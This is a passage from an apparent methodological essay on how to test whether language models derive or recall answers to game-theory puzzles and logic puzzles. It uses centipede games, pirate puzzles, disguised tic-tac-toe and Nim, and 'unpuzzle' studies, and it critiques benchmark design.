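If B passes at the sixth decision, both players get nothing in one version and split the points equally in the other. Either way, B does better by taking 180. At the fifth decision, A therefore takes 150 rather than pass and get 60. At the fourth, B takes 120 rather than pass and get 50. By the same reasoning, each player takes at every earlier decision, down to the first, where A takes 30 because passing would leave A with 20. The players get 40 points in total, though they could have had 240 by waiting until the last decision.

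People rarely play like this. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), McKelvey and Palfrey found that the first player took at the first decision in only 37 of 662 games. They showed that if players believe there is a small chance that the other player is an altruist, a selfish player can gain by passing for a while. In the game above, A should pass at the first decision if the chance that B also passes is more than one in seven, because A can take 90 at the third decision if B passes.

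Studies disagree about whether chess players are an exception. Palacios-Huerta and Volij, in *Field Centipedes* (2009), reported that 69% of the chess players they tested stopped immediately, as did every grandmaster. But Levitt, List and Sadoff, in *Checkmate* (2011), found that chess players almost never stopped immediately. Palacios-Huerta and Volij also found that students played closer to the equilibrium when they faced chess players, which suggests that expectations about the opponent explain much of how people play.

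The same players also played Race to 100, in which two people take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. It is much like the stone game, and a player gains nothing from generosity or trust. Many of the chess players worked backward correctly in this game, but their success was not systematically related to their moves in the centipede game. A tester who had seen only the centipede moves would have underestimated their ability to work backward.

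Philosophers and game theorists also disagree about whether rational players must stop at once. Aumann proved in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995) that players with common knowledge of rationality reach the backward-induction outcome. Common knowledge of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His definition of rationality requires players to choose rationally even at decisions that play never reaches.

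The objection is that B gets to move only if A has passed, which a rational A never does according to the argument. So B has just seen evidence against one of the argument's assumptions. If B concludes that A is likely to pass again, B should pass too, in the hope of taking 120 instead of 60. A may foresee this and so have a good reason to pass at the start. Pettit and Sugden made this kind of objection about the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989).

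Backward induction requires B to treat A's pass as an isolated slip rather than a clue to how A will play later. Neither the payoffs nor the definition of a rational choice seems to settle which reading is right. The wording of the pirate puzzle settles it by stipulation. If a centipede question doesn't, a model that passes and explains why may have a defensible answer.

### Models in the centipede game

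Affonso included centipede games with six and ten decisions, but reported their results only as part of a broader score for strategic depth, which also covers games such as guessing a fraction of the average guess. In all three pairs of models Affonso compared, the version that reasoned before answering had the higher score.

Saponara and colleagues presented each of the six decisions to eight models and measured the probability that each model would take. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B took almost every time at most decisions. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an equal split at the end, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third decision on.

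The researchers also gave the models the same comprehension test as the human participants. Most models passed it more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed less than 23% of the time. So two of the three models whose moves looked most like backward induction apparently didn't understand the game well enough to carry it out. The evidence for this is weaker for GPT-5.4 Nano than for Qwen3.5-9B, because GPT-5.4 Nano failed mainly on a single question.

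In another part of the study, the researchers showed the models earlier choices that indicated how much a person cared about other people's payoffs, and told the models to act accordingly. At nearly every decision, the models took less often when the person was more generous. Only the goals changed; the points at stake, and therefore the solution for two selfish players, stayed the same.

Saponara and colleagues had also varied the question. In one prompt they told the model that it was a participant and should make the choice it most preferred, and in another they asked it to predict what a participant would choose. The answers differed little. Neither prompt was about what perfectly rational players would do, and a model that has learned how people behave should often predict a pass. The researchers also switched off reasoning and used only the first token of each answer, so these results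 are weak evidence of what the models could work out by writing out their reasoning.

### Two benchmarks from 2024

GAMA-Bench, the benchmark in which Huang and colleagues used the pirate game, shows how hard it is to score play. Ten copies of one model played ten pirates dividing 100 coins. Each proposal's score was the sum of the differences between the pirates' shares and those in the standard solution, so lower was better. In a sample run with GPT-3.5, the fiercest pirate claimed all 100 coins, and the others voted him down. The next tried to keep 99 and was also voted down. The third kept 50, gave 44 to the meekest pirate and one to each of the others, and survived. These proposals scored 8, 6 and 94, so the one that survived scored worst.

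The two fatal proposals scored far better than the one that passed, because the measure ignores whether a proposal passes. Suppose the first pirate had kept 91 coins and given one to each of the other nine. Four of those nine would have got nothing from the next proposer, so rational pirates would have passed the proposal. Its distance from the solution is 10, which is worse than the 8 for claiming all the coins, a proposal that gets the first pirate thrown overboard.

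The benchmark's rule for votes is also mistaken, because it counts acceptance as correct whenever a pirate gets two or more coins. The pirate next in line would keep 96 coins if the current proposal failed, so he should reject an offer of two, but the benchmark would mark that vote wrong.

The sample run earned 80.6 out of 100, even though no proposal matched the solution and many votes were wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the 13 models, averaged 87.9 across five runs. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the instructions in four ways, GPT-3.5's scores varied widely in three of the eight games, including this one. All these models are old, and their scores have little bearing on current models.

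In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) instead asked multiple-choice questions with definite answers. The approach was sound, but the sample question on backward induction can be answered without it. Alice starts by choosing between two branches of a game. On the first branch, Bob can stop with 4 points for Alice and 3 for himself, or let Alice choose between (6, 2) and (3, 6). On the second, Bob can stop with (2, 5), or let Alice choose between (5, 4) and (1, 7). The task is to choose Alice's move once play has reached her choice between (6, 2) and (3, 6), which only requires seeing that 6 is more than 3.

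Asking about Alice's first move would be better. If Bob continued on the first branch, Alice would choose (6, 2), so he stops and she gets 4. If he continued on the second, she would choose (5, 4), so he stops and she gets 2. She should therefore start with the first branch. But someone who simply heads for the largest payoff, 6, would also choose that branch. If Alice got 1 instead of 4 when Bob stopped there, she should choose the second branch, and this shortcut would give the wrong answer.

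In the sample question on subgame perfection, a player must decide whether to accept $30 out of $100 when refusing leaves both players with nothing. This again takes one comparison, and it leaves out the harder question of what the other player should have offered. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 14 models tested, did no better than random guessing on the benchmark's harder grades. Even a high score on questions like these would not have shown that a model could work backward.

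Some researchers try to infer the reasoning from the moves. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the choices of 22 language models in 13 games, some of them sequential. Their method estimates how many steps of reasoning about the other player best explain the choices, allowing for random error. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most of the games. However, the method assumes that players care only about the payoffs in the table, so a model that reasons well but values fairness could look like a shallow reasoner, as in the centipede game.

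### When the prompt contains the answer

A direct way to separate a model's ability to solve a game from how it chooses to play is to ask it for both the solution and a move. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) came close to this in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* by putting the solution in the prompt. Four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families played a 50-round prisoner's dilemma, each against a copy of itself, with a prompt that named mutual defection as the equilibrium. When asked only for a move, the three larger models cooperated in every round. When told to reason step by step first, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time, and the two Qwen models moved most of the way towards defection.

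Those 50 rounds of cooperation can't show that the models were unable to find the equilibrium, since they had it in front of them. The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" turned out to be responsible. Neutral labels ended the constant cooperation, while deleting the sentence about the equilibrium changed nothing. (Affonso's games already used neutral letters, so these two words in the prompt can't explain the cooperation of Claude Opus 4.6.)

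Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models' response to those words, rather than a lack of competence, suppressed equilibrium play. Their other results fit that conclusion less well. In 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of cases and Llama-3-70B in none. These models seem both to have ignored a solution they were given and to have been poor at finding one themselves.

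*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a related gap in games with hidden information, such as the opponent's type. The researchers recovered the models' beliefs about this information from their internal states, and also asked the models to state their beliefs. The models often failed to turn either kind of belief into the best move. A model may therefore choose a bad move even after judging the situation correctly.

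Asking for the solution also has a weakness, because the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes models that were perfectly accurate on textbook games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but did much worse on newly generated ones. Players in those games move simultaneously, but the same risk applies to the centipede game, where "take at once" is as well known as the 98 coins in the pirate puzzle. Tests should therefore use new payoffs.

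Current models can play very well. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), 99% of GPT-6 Astra's moves across 27 solved games gave up no payoff against the computed equilibrium. Most other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95% on the hardest of these games. When a model this strong cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, the reason is more likely to be its goals or its view of the opponent than an inability to find the equilibrium.

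### Asking for the whole plan

A good question states the players' goals and what they expect of each other, uses unfamiliar payoffs, and asks for the choice at every decision. The following wording adapts the centipede game:

> Players A and B take turns, starting with A, for up to six decisions. At each decision the player to move can take, which ends the game, or pass. Taking at decisions 1 to 6 gives A and B these points, with A's first: (30, 10), (20, 60), (35, 30), (40, 120), (150, 50), (60, 180). If nobody takes, both get 100. Each player wants as many points as possible and cares about nothing else. Both know these rules and expect each other to follow them at every decision, whatever has happened before. What does the player to move choose at each of the six decisions, including any that play would never reach?

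The only payoff for taking that changes is A's at the third decision, which is now 35 instead of 90. The players still take at the last three decisions. A passes at the third, because B will then take and leave A with 40 instead of 35. B passes at the second to get 120 instead of 60, and A passes at the first to get 40 instead of 30. The correct plan is to pass at the first three decisions and take at the last three. A model that recalls "take at once" gets it wrong, and so does one that always favours cooperation. A random guess at the whole plan is right one time in 64, compared with one time in two for a guess at the first move alone.

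The tester should let the model write out its reasoning and should check separately that it understands the rules, for example by asking what each player gets if B takes at the fourth decision. A more thorough check is to ask for the complete game tree, which a program can compare with the correct one. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) tested models on turning descriptions of 18 games into game trees. Using a purpose-built procedure, GPT-4o succeeded at least once in five attempts on every game.

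To also test how the model plays, the tester can start a new conversation, make the model player A, and tell it to earn as many points as possible against a program that maximizes its own points at every decision. These instructions remove the usual reasons for departing from the solution. If the model gives the right plan when asked for it but takes at the first decision when it plays, it has still done the induction correctly, and the tester should record the move as a separate result.

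## Keeping the logic and changing the story

A disguised version of a puzzle keeps the logic of the original but changes the story, vocabulary or notation. A model that relies on recalling answers should do worse on it because the familiar names and phrases are gone, while a model that derives its answers should do about as well as before.

To make a disguise, a tester lists every move, payoff and ending in the original rules, then finds a counterpart for each in a new story. The game with 21 stones can become a game about dates:

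> Two players take turns moving a marker along a calendar. It starts on 6 March, and each move takes it forward one, two or three days. The player who moves it to 27 March wins, and it cannot go past that date. Which date should the first player move it to?

The number of days left corresponds to the number of stones in the pile. Taking one stone becomes moving to 7 March, which leaves 20 days, so the old answer key still works once its moves are translated into dates. The rule "leave a multiple of four" applies to the days left, not the date. A solver who applies it to the date moves to 8 March and loses.

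Many ways of disguising a logic puzzle change only part of it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) gives instructions for having a model rewrite logic puzzles. One method rewords every clue but keeps all names and numbers, another replaces the items according to a plan, and a third shuffles the clues. Rewording and shuffling alone would probably leave a famous puzzle recognisable. Researchers can also write entirely new settings. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) adds four new stories to three classic ones.

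The answer to a disguised puzzle is the original answer in new words, so a model that recognises the calendar puzzle as the stone game can recall "take 1" and translate it. If accuracy holds steady, the model may therefore be deriving its answers, or it may have recognised the puzzle despite the disguise. If accuracy falls, the model may have relied on recall, or the new text may be harder to read.

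### Tic-tac-toe without a board

In August 2026, Rada and Lisý reported how nine models played tic-tac-toe and Nim in ordinary and disguised forms. In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so generosity and trust don't complicate the results as they do in the centipede game. A program can also compare every move with perfect play.

The researchers sorted the models into three tiers by expected ability. The efficient tier was GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS 120B, the intermediate tier was GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 122B, and the frontier tier was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2. Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent and moved first in half of them. A move counted as a mistake if a perfect player would never choose it. The researchers left out positions where every legal move was equally good.

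The mildest disguise of tic-tac-toe drops the game's name and replaces X and O with B and W. Another removes the board. Players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers can be arranged in a magic square, with rows 2, 7, 6; 9, 5, 1; and 4, 3, 8, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and the square has eight lines, so every winning set is a line. A player who holds 2 and 7 threatens to win by taking 6, just as a player with two marks in the top row threatens to win by taking the third square.

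A harder version adds 5 to every number, so players claim numbers from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30. The last version is a story about crossing a river 15 units wide. Players claim jump lengths from 1 to 9, and a player wins by holding three that add up to exactly 15.

The table gives the percentage of moves that were mistakes, followed in brackets by the percentage of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

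| Model | Ordinary game | New markers | Magic square | Magic square plus 5 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12.0 | 12.9 (83) | 11.2 (93) | 21.5 (42) | 15.6 (48) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4.4 | 5.0 (100) | 0.9 (92) | 0.9 (26) | 29.7 (19) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.9 | 11.3 (94) | 9.9 (95) | 22.1 (54) | 16.5 (74) |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.8 | 7.7 (36) | 3.3 (59) | 2.9 (58) | 4.7 (86) |
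| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5 | 0.0 (99) | 0.0 (83) | 0.5 (41) | 0.0 (76) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.1 | 4.4 (100) | 0.0 (100) | 1.4 (63) | 27.9 (44) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 (49) | 0.0 (58) | 0.5 (44) | 0.9 (71) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 (98) | 0.0 (99) | 0.0 (83) | 0.0 (98) |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.3 | 1.8 (42) | 0.0 (91) | 6.3 (28) | 4.1 (76) |

Rada and Lisý conclude that performance changed little. This is true of the frontier models, whose error rates rose by no more than about two percentage points under any disguise. But four of the six smaller models did much worse on at least one disguise. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS made about twice as many mistakes when the researchers added 5, and the error rates of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 rose from about 5% to almost 30% on the river story. The researchers call these declines idiosyncratic because no disguise hurt every model.

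The two models may have done worse on the river story because they misunderstood it. A reader could easily think that a player's first three jumps have to cross the river, whereas a tic-tac-toe player who holds four squares can win with any three of them. The models probably didn't need to see a board, since both played very well with the shifted magic square.

No model did worse on the plain magic square than on the ordinary board, and most did better. Rada and Lisý suggest that the models had learned the magic square in training. Adding three numbers may also be easier for a language model than tracking a grid written as text.

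### When the model recognises the game

A model that recognises tic-tac-toe behind the numbers can use what it knows about the original. It might recall that the centre is a strong square, translate that into claiming 5, and then block whenever the opponent has two in a line. This is rule recall, and in a game this small it can produce the same moves as derivation. (Recognition can also mislead, as when a famous story hides a question that has become trivial, but in a faithful disguise it can only help.)

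Models are even more likely to recall a rule in Nim, because a formula identifies the losing positions. Rada and Lisý used heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones, and the player who took the last stone lost. In binary, these heaps are 001, 011, 101 and 111. Each column has an even number of ones, so the player to move loses against perfect play. The same test works until no heap has more than one stone. After that, counting the heaps is enough.

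Under the ordinary rules of Nim, models made mistakes on between 0% and 4.5% of moves. Three other versions kept the logic but changed the story, so that players dimmed light bulbs, helped four characters escape across a grid, or added stones until the heaps reached fixed sizes. The frontier models made mistakes on less than 1% of moves in every version. Smaller models had the most trouble with adding stones, but even there the worst of them, GPT-OSS, made mistakes on only 8.3% of moves.

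Most of the models usually named Nim in their reasoning. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named it in only 76% and 71% of summaries for the version with added stones, but still played almost perfectly. Rada and Lisý take this as a sign of reasoning rather than recall. However, both models evidently recognised Nim in most cases and could then have applied the formula to the number of stones still to be added.

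Their best evidence comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With new markers, it named tic-tac-toe almost every time and made mistakes on 5% of moves. With the shifted magic square, it named the game only 26% of the time and made mistakes on less than 1%. If its mistakes came from faulty memories of tic-tac-toe, they should have become more common when it stopped recognising the game.

The argument has gaps. A model may recognise a game without naming it, so the percentages are minimums. The count also included only responses that named tic-tac-toe, so a model that subtracted 5 and recognised the magic square would have been counted as recognising nothing. On the river story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game even less often and also played much worse. Rada and Lisý point out that its play fell less steeply than its recognition, but that would also happen if recognition helped and the model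 could partly manage without it. A more informative test would compare, within one disguise, the moves where the model named the game with those where it didn't.

I think the results show that the stronger models don't depend on the familiar board or vocabulary. The results don't show whether those models worked through the remaining moves or used general rules such as blocking.

The disguises also made the models write more. GPT-5.4 used about 800 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 3,600 in the river story, while GPT-5 nano went from 7,200 to 15,500. The models could be using the extra tokens to translate the story into a known game or to calculate the moves afresh. A tester who limits the length of the reasoning might see a large drop in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the models rely on recall.

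### Connect Four

The frontier models did much worse at Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into a grid and try to line up four. Rada and Lisý used the ordinary rules and had each model play ten games against each of two opponents. All three models won every game against an opponent that moved at random. They lost every game to a strong but imperfect program that used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a move is by playing out many random games after it.

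With perfect play, the first player wins on move 41. The models lost after making about ten moves each, and GLM-5.2 lost after about six. Rada and Lisý conclude that the models go wrong in the opening, but such quick losses could also come from missing a direct threat.

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost all ten of these games even though it had played tic-tac-toe and Nim without a mistake. Connect Four has no formula as short as Nim's, and it has far too many positions for a model to label in its written reasoning. The losses show that perfect play in small games doesn't carry over to a large one, but they are little evidence about how models solve puzzles as small as those with five pirates or 21 stones.

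### Large drops on famous puzzles

In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) found much larger effects with two famous puzzles, usually called the Einstein puzzle and the Zebra puzzle. Each describes five neighbours with different nationalities, house colours, drinks, pets and brands of tobacco. About 15 clues, such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house", determine who has what. The solution is a grid of 25 cells.

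The researchers turned the clues into symbols, replaced some of the items, and turned the symbols back into sentences. In some versions they replaced between one and all five of the categories, so that drinks might become hobbies. In others they kept the categories and replaced the items within them, so that yellow might become azure. Another version changed only the phrasing. The score was the share of cells filled in correctly. Placing items at random within the right categories scores 20% on average.

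GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle, but their scores fell as Beyer and Reed replaced more categories, dropping close to 20% with all five replaced. DeepSeek-R1 still did well with two categories replaced but got worse after that. On the Zebra puzzle, GPT-4o mini filled in 97% of the cells after rephrasing alone, but with more than two categories replaced, only R1 ever did significantly better than chance.

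When only some categories had changed, R1 filled in the unchanged rows perfectly but made mistakes in the changed ones. The clues link the categories, and a solver working from them would normally need the replaced items to place the familiar ones, so R1 had probably remembered parts of the original grid.

Beyer and Reed also generated 4,250 new puzzles. The open models they tested did about as badly on the disguised classics as on new puzzles of the same size. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of them, filled in only 34% of cells on new five-by-five puzzles. The similar scores support the view that the good results on the original classics came from recall. However, the results on the disguised puzzles come from only about three runs per version, and R1's scores varied widely between runs.

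Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, kept the story and changed the numbers. Their Alice in Wonderland problem says that Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters, and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. The four versions differ only slightly:

| Version | Correct answer |
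|---|---|
| 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

GPT-4 was almost always wrong on the third version and almost always right on the fourth. It averaged 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3 Opus, and most other models averaged below 40%. Each figure comes from at least 30 attempts per version and prompt.

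The researchers checked whether the models could interpret the setting by asking easier questions about the same family. One was how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question. Models that had failed the original did well on these, and most of the variation disappeared. So the models could read the sentences and do the sum, but didn't reliably count Alice as one of her brother's sisters.

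The versions also change whether the brothers or the sisters come first, so the numbers may not be the only cause of the swings. GPT-4's results were most extreme in two versions, one that lists four sisters and then one brother, and another that lists four brothers and then one sister. Testing every pair of numbers in both orders would separate these effects.

Reasoning models did better but were still uneven. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, and their scores varied widely between versions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged over 70% across this and two harder problems, and their scores varied much less. All the models in the study are well behind current ones.

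### How much model generation explains

The models that failed badly on disguised puzzles date mostly from 2023 to mid-2025, and the ones that did well are mostly newer. But the tasks also differ in size, since tic-tac-toe is much smaller than a grid with 15 clues. A fair comparison would test several generations of models on the same tasks.

For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 planning tasks in eight settings, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The model has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a program checks whether the sequence works. The tasks require many dependent steps, but they don't test backward induction because there is no opponent. The researchers also made a disguised version of the tasks by replacing every name with a random string of characters.

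| Model | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with random names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Newer models generally lost less, although GPT-5 lost a larger share than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1's result also fits its middling performance on the disguised grids and the Alice problem. Model generation therefore probably explains much of the difference between the studies, but not all of it, since some small models from 2025 and 2026 still struggled with the river story.

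Corrêa and colleagues also provide better evidence on recognition than the tic-tac-toe study does. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight settings despite the random names, and never identified the other four. The number of solved tasks fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the settings it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition made almost no difference to the loss, so the model can't have depended on identifying the setting.

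GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the strongest models, and a change of names is unlikely to lower their successors' accuracy much. Testers should expect a current model's accuracy to hold steady on a disguised puzzle, and that result rules out little beyond simple answer recall. A large drop would be more surprising, and the first thing to check would be whether the new story kept the puzzle's logic.

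### Checking the disguise

Changing the names in a puzzle can make it harder to read. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5 72B the same 40 block-stacking tasks while replacing more and more of the names with meaningless ones. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40% when all the names were meaningless. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions that the rules didn't allow.

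Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the names. But the ordinary names are also the ones used for these tasks in textbooks and training data. Replacing them removes a cue for recall and makes the text harder to read, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A tester can separate the effects of recall and reading difficulty by disguising a new puzzle of similar difficulty in the same way. Suppose the disguise lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% on the famous puzzle and from 80% to 70% on the new one. Reading difficulty would then account for about 10 points of the 30-point drop, and the other 20 would suggest recall.

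It also helps to test easy cases in the new wording. In the calendar game, these include starting the marker on 24 March, where the player to move can win at once, and on 23 March, where every move lets the opponent win. A model that gets these wrong has probably misunderstood the rules, so its answer for a 6 March start is weak evidence about recall.

Changing the story can also accidentally change the logic. The original Zebra puzzle says that the green house is immediately to the right of the ivory house. In Beyer and Reed's rephrased version, the person who likes green is "to the right of" the person who likes ivory. If this can mean anywhere to the right, the puzzle has a second solution, even when every other clue keeps its strict meaning. In that solution, ivory is first, green is fourth, and the Ukrainian, not the Japanese, owns the zebra. It matches the official grid in 11 of 25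 cells, so a solver who found it would score 44%.

Beyer and Reed noticed that the GPT models often read such clues loosely, and counted this as an error. The ambiguity can mislead a solver who works from the clues but not one who remembers the original grid, so the flaw penalises the behaviour the test is meant to reward. In a smaller slip, automatically replacing "blue" with "motorbike" turned the tobacco brand Bluemaster into "motorbikemaster".

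A new story can change the logic of the pirate puzzle just as easily. Suppose there are 100 coins, a proposal needs more than half of the votes, and people leave a meeting instead of going overboard. If leaving does them no harm, P2 no longer has a reason to vote for P3 without payment, so P3 has to give him a coin. With five players, P5 still keeps 97 coins, but the two-coin payment can now go only to P1, where in the original it could go to P1 or P2. An answer key that records only P5's share would not show the change.

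To check that the disguised puzzle keeps the original logic, the tester can have someone who hasn't seen the original turn the new text into rules for a program. After translation, the program's solutions should match the original solutions exactly. If the person has to guess what a sentence means, the tester should rewrite that sentence.

Finally, the disguise itself may be familiar. The magic square is an old puzzle, and a new disguise can become familiar once someone publishes it. Nezhurina and colleagues released the Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved almost every version of it but failed badly on a closely related problem that the researchers had not yet published. They suspected that the original had entered the model's training data.

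To see whether training could produce this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most versions, but stayed poor on the closely related puzzle. Because the researchers knew the model had practised the original, this result also shows that changing a puzzle can detect such practice.

Testers should therefore write new disguises, keep them off the web, and change the numbers each time. They can also ask the model in a separate conversation whether the text resembles a known puzzle, since asking before it answers could help it recognize the original. If the model names the original in either that conversation or its written reasoning, the disguise has failed for that model, and a correct answer may come from a remembered rule.

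## Keeping the story and changing one rule

Unlike a disguise, which changes the story but keeps the logic, a one-rule variant keeps the story and changes a rule so that the correct answer is different. In the pirate puzzle, for example, replacing "at least half" with "more than half" lowers P5's share from 98 coins to 97, but a model that relies on answer recall should still output 98.

If a model still gives the old answer after the rule changes, that is strong evidence of recall on that item, as long as an ordinary mistake wouldn't produce the same answer. Under the stricter threshold, a solver who considers only the first vote would also say 98, so the variant in which indifferent pirates vote in favour is a better test. Its correct answer is 100, and a solver who says 98 has paid for two votes that the rule makes free. A model that gives the new answer isn't repeating a remembered answer,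 but it may still be applying a remembered rule.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles by hand to make their answers obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". If a model solves the hard original but fails the easy version, difficulty can't explain the failure.

In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because the other two counts would then both be zero and leave the same remainder when divided by three. The three counts start with remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two counts by one and raises the other by two, which shifts all three remainders by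 the same amount, so they stay different.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all 47 can end up maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro still worked through the remainders and answered that the chameleons could not all become the same color.

An error like this could mean that the model recalled the familiar solution, or that it is bad at the simple problem too. To find out, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the unpuzzles to new settings. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third team. The solution is again to pair off the two equal groups, but the text no longer resembles the famous puzzle. If a model solves the football version but fails the chameleon version, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar text is the likely cause of its error.

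The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these 64 puzzles.

| Model | Original | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
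| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model scored 5 to 19 percentage points higher on the unpuzzles in their new settings than in their familiar wording. On the full set of 97, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 79.4% on the originals and 17.5% on the unpuzzles, while o3 scored 87.6% and 74.2%.

These figures exaggerate how often a small edit misleads a model. People writing unpuzzles were told to keep an edit only if large models still gave the original solution or answer, and otherwise to try another. The new settings were filtered the opposite way, because the model that wrote each one (o1 or one of the Gemini Flash models) had to start again if it couldn't solve it. Choosing hard unpuzzles and easy new settings would produce some gap even for a model that had never seen the originals. For o3, the gap is only about three puzzles, which is weak evidence that the original puzzles mislead it.

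The content of the wrong answers is better evidence. Malek and colleagues found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and 22 of those 38 reached a wrong answer by reproducing the original solution almost exactly. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the corresponding numbers were 80 and 40. A model that reproduces the old solution to a changed problem is recalling it, regardless of how the researchers chose the items.

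Six of those 38 solutions by o1 still ended with the right answer, including the one to the chameleon unpuzzle. There, o1 found that the remainders ruled out purple and yellow but not maroon, and concluded that all the chameleons could turn maroon. Its argument doesn't prove that they can reach that outcome, only that the remainders don't rule it out. o1 had recalled a rule that happened to give the right answer, and a tester who marked only the final answer would have missed the flaw in its reasoning.

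### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used a score to measure memorisation on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one example, Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knave.

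Jacob says that he and Oliver are the same type, which means Oliver must be a knight. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is also a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two are different types and Oliver is again a knight. Oliver's claim that Jacob is a knave is therefore true. If Oliver had instead called Jacob a knight, Jacob would be a knight. Xie and colleagues wrote a program that makes small changes like this and computes the new answers.

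Their memorisation score is

accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 80 out of 100 puzzles, and still solves 60 of those 80 when they change. Its accuracy is 0.8 and its consistency is 0.75, so its score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. In other words, it solves 20 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

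A low score can mean that a model reasons well or that it hardly solves anything, so readers need the model's accuracy to interpret it. The score also counts ordinary mistakes as memorisation. For example, a model that has memorised nothing might have an 80% chance of solving any puzzle, changed or not. On average it will solve 80 out of 100, and 64 of those again after the change, for a score of 0.16. A tester can estimate how much ordinary mistakes add to the score by giving the model each puzzle twice without changing it, or by calculating the score on puzzles that the model can't have seen.

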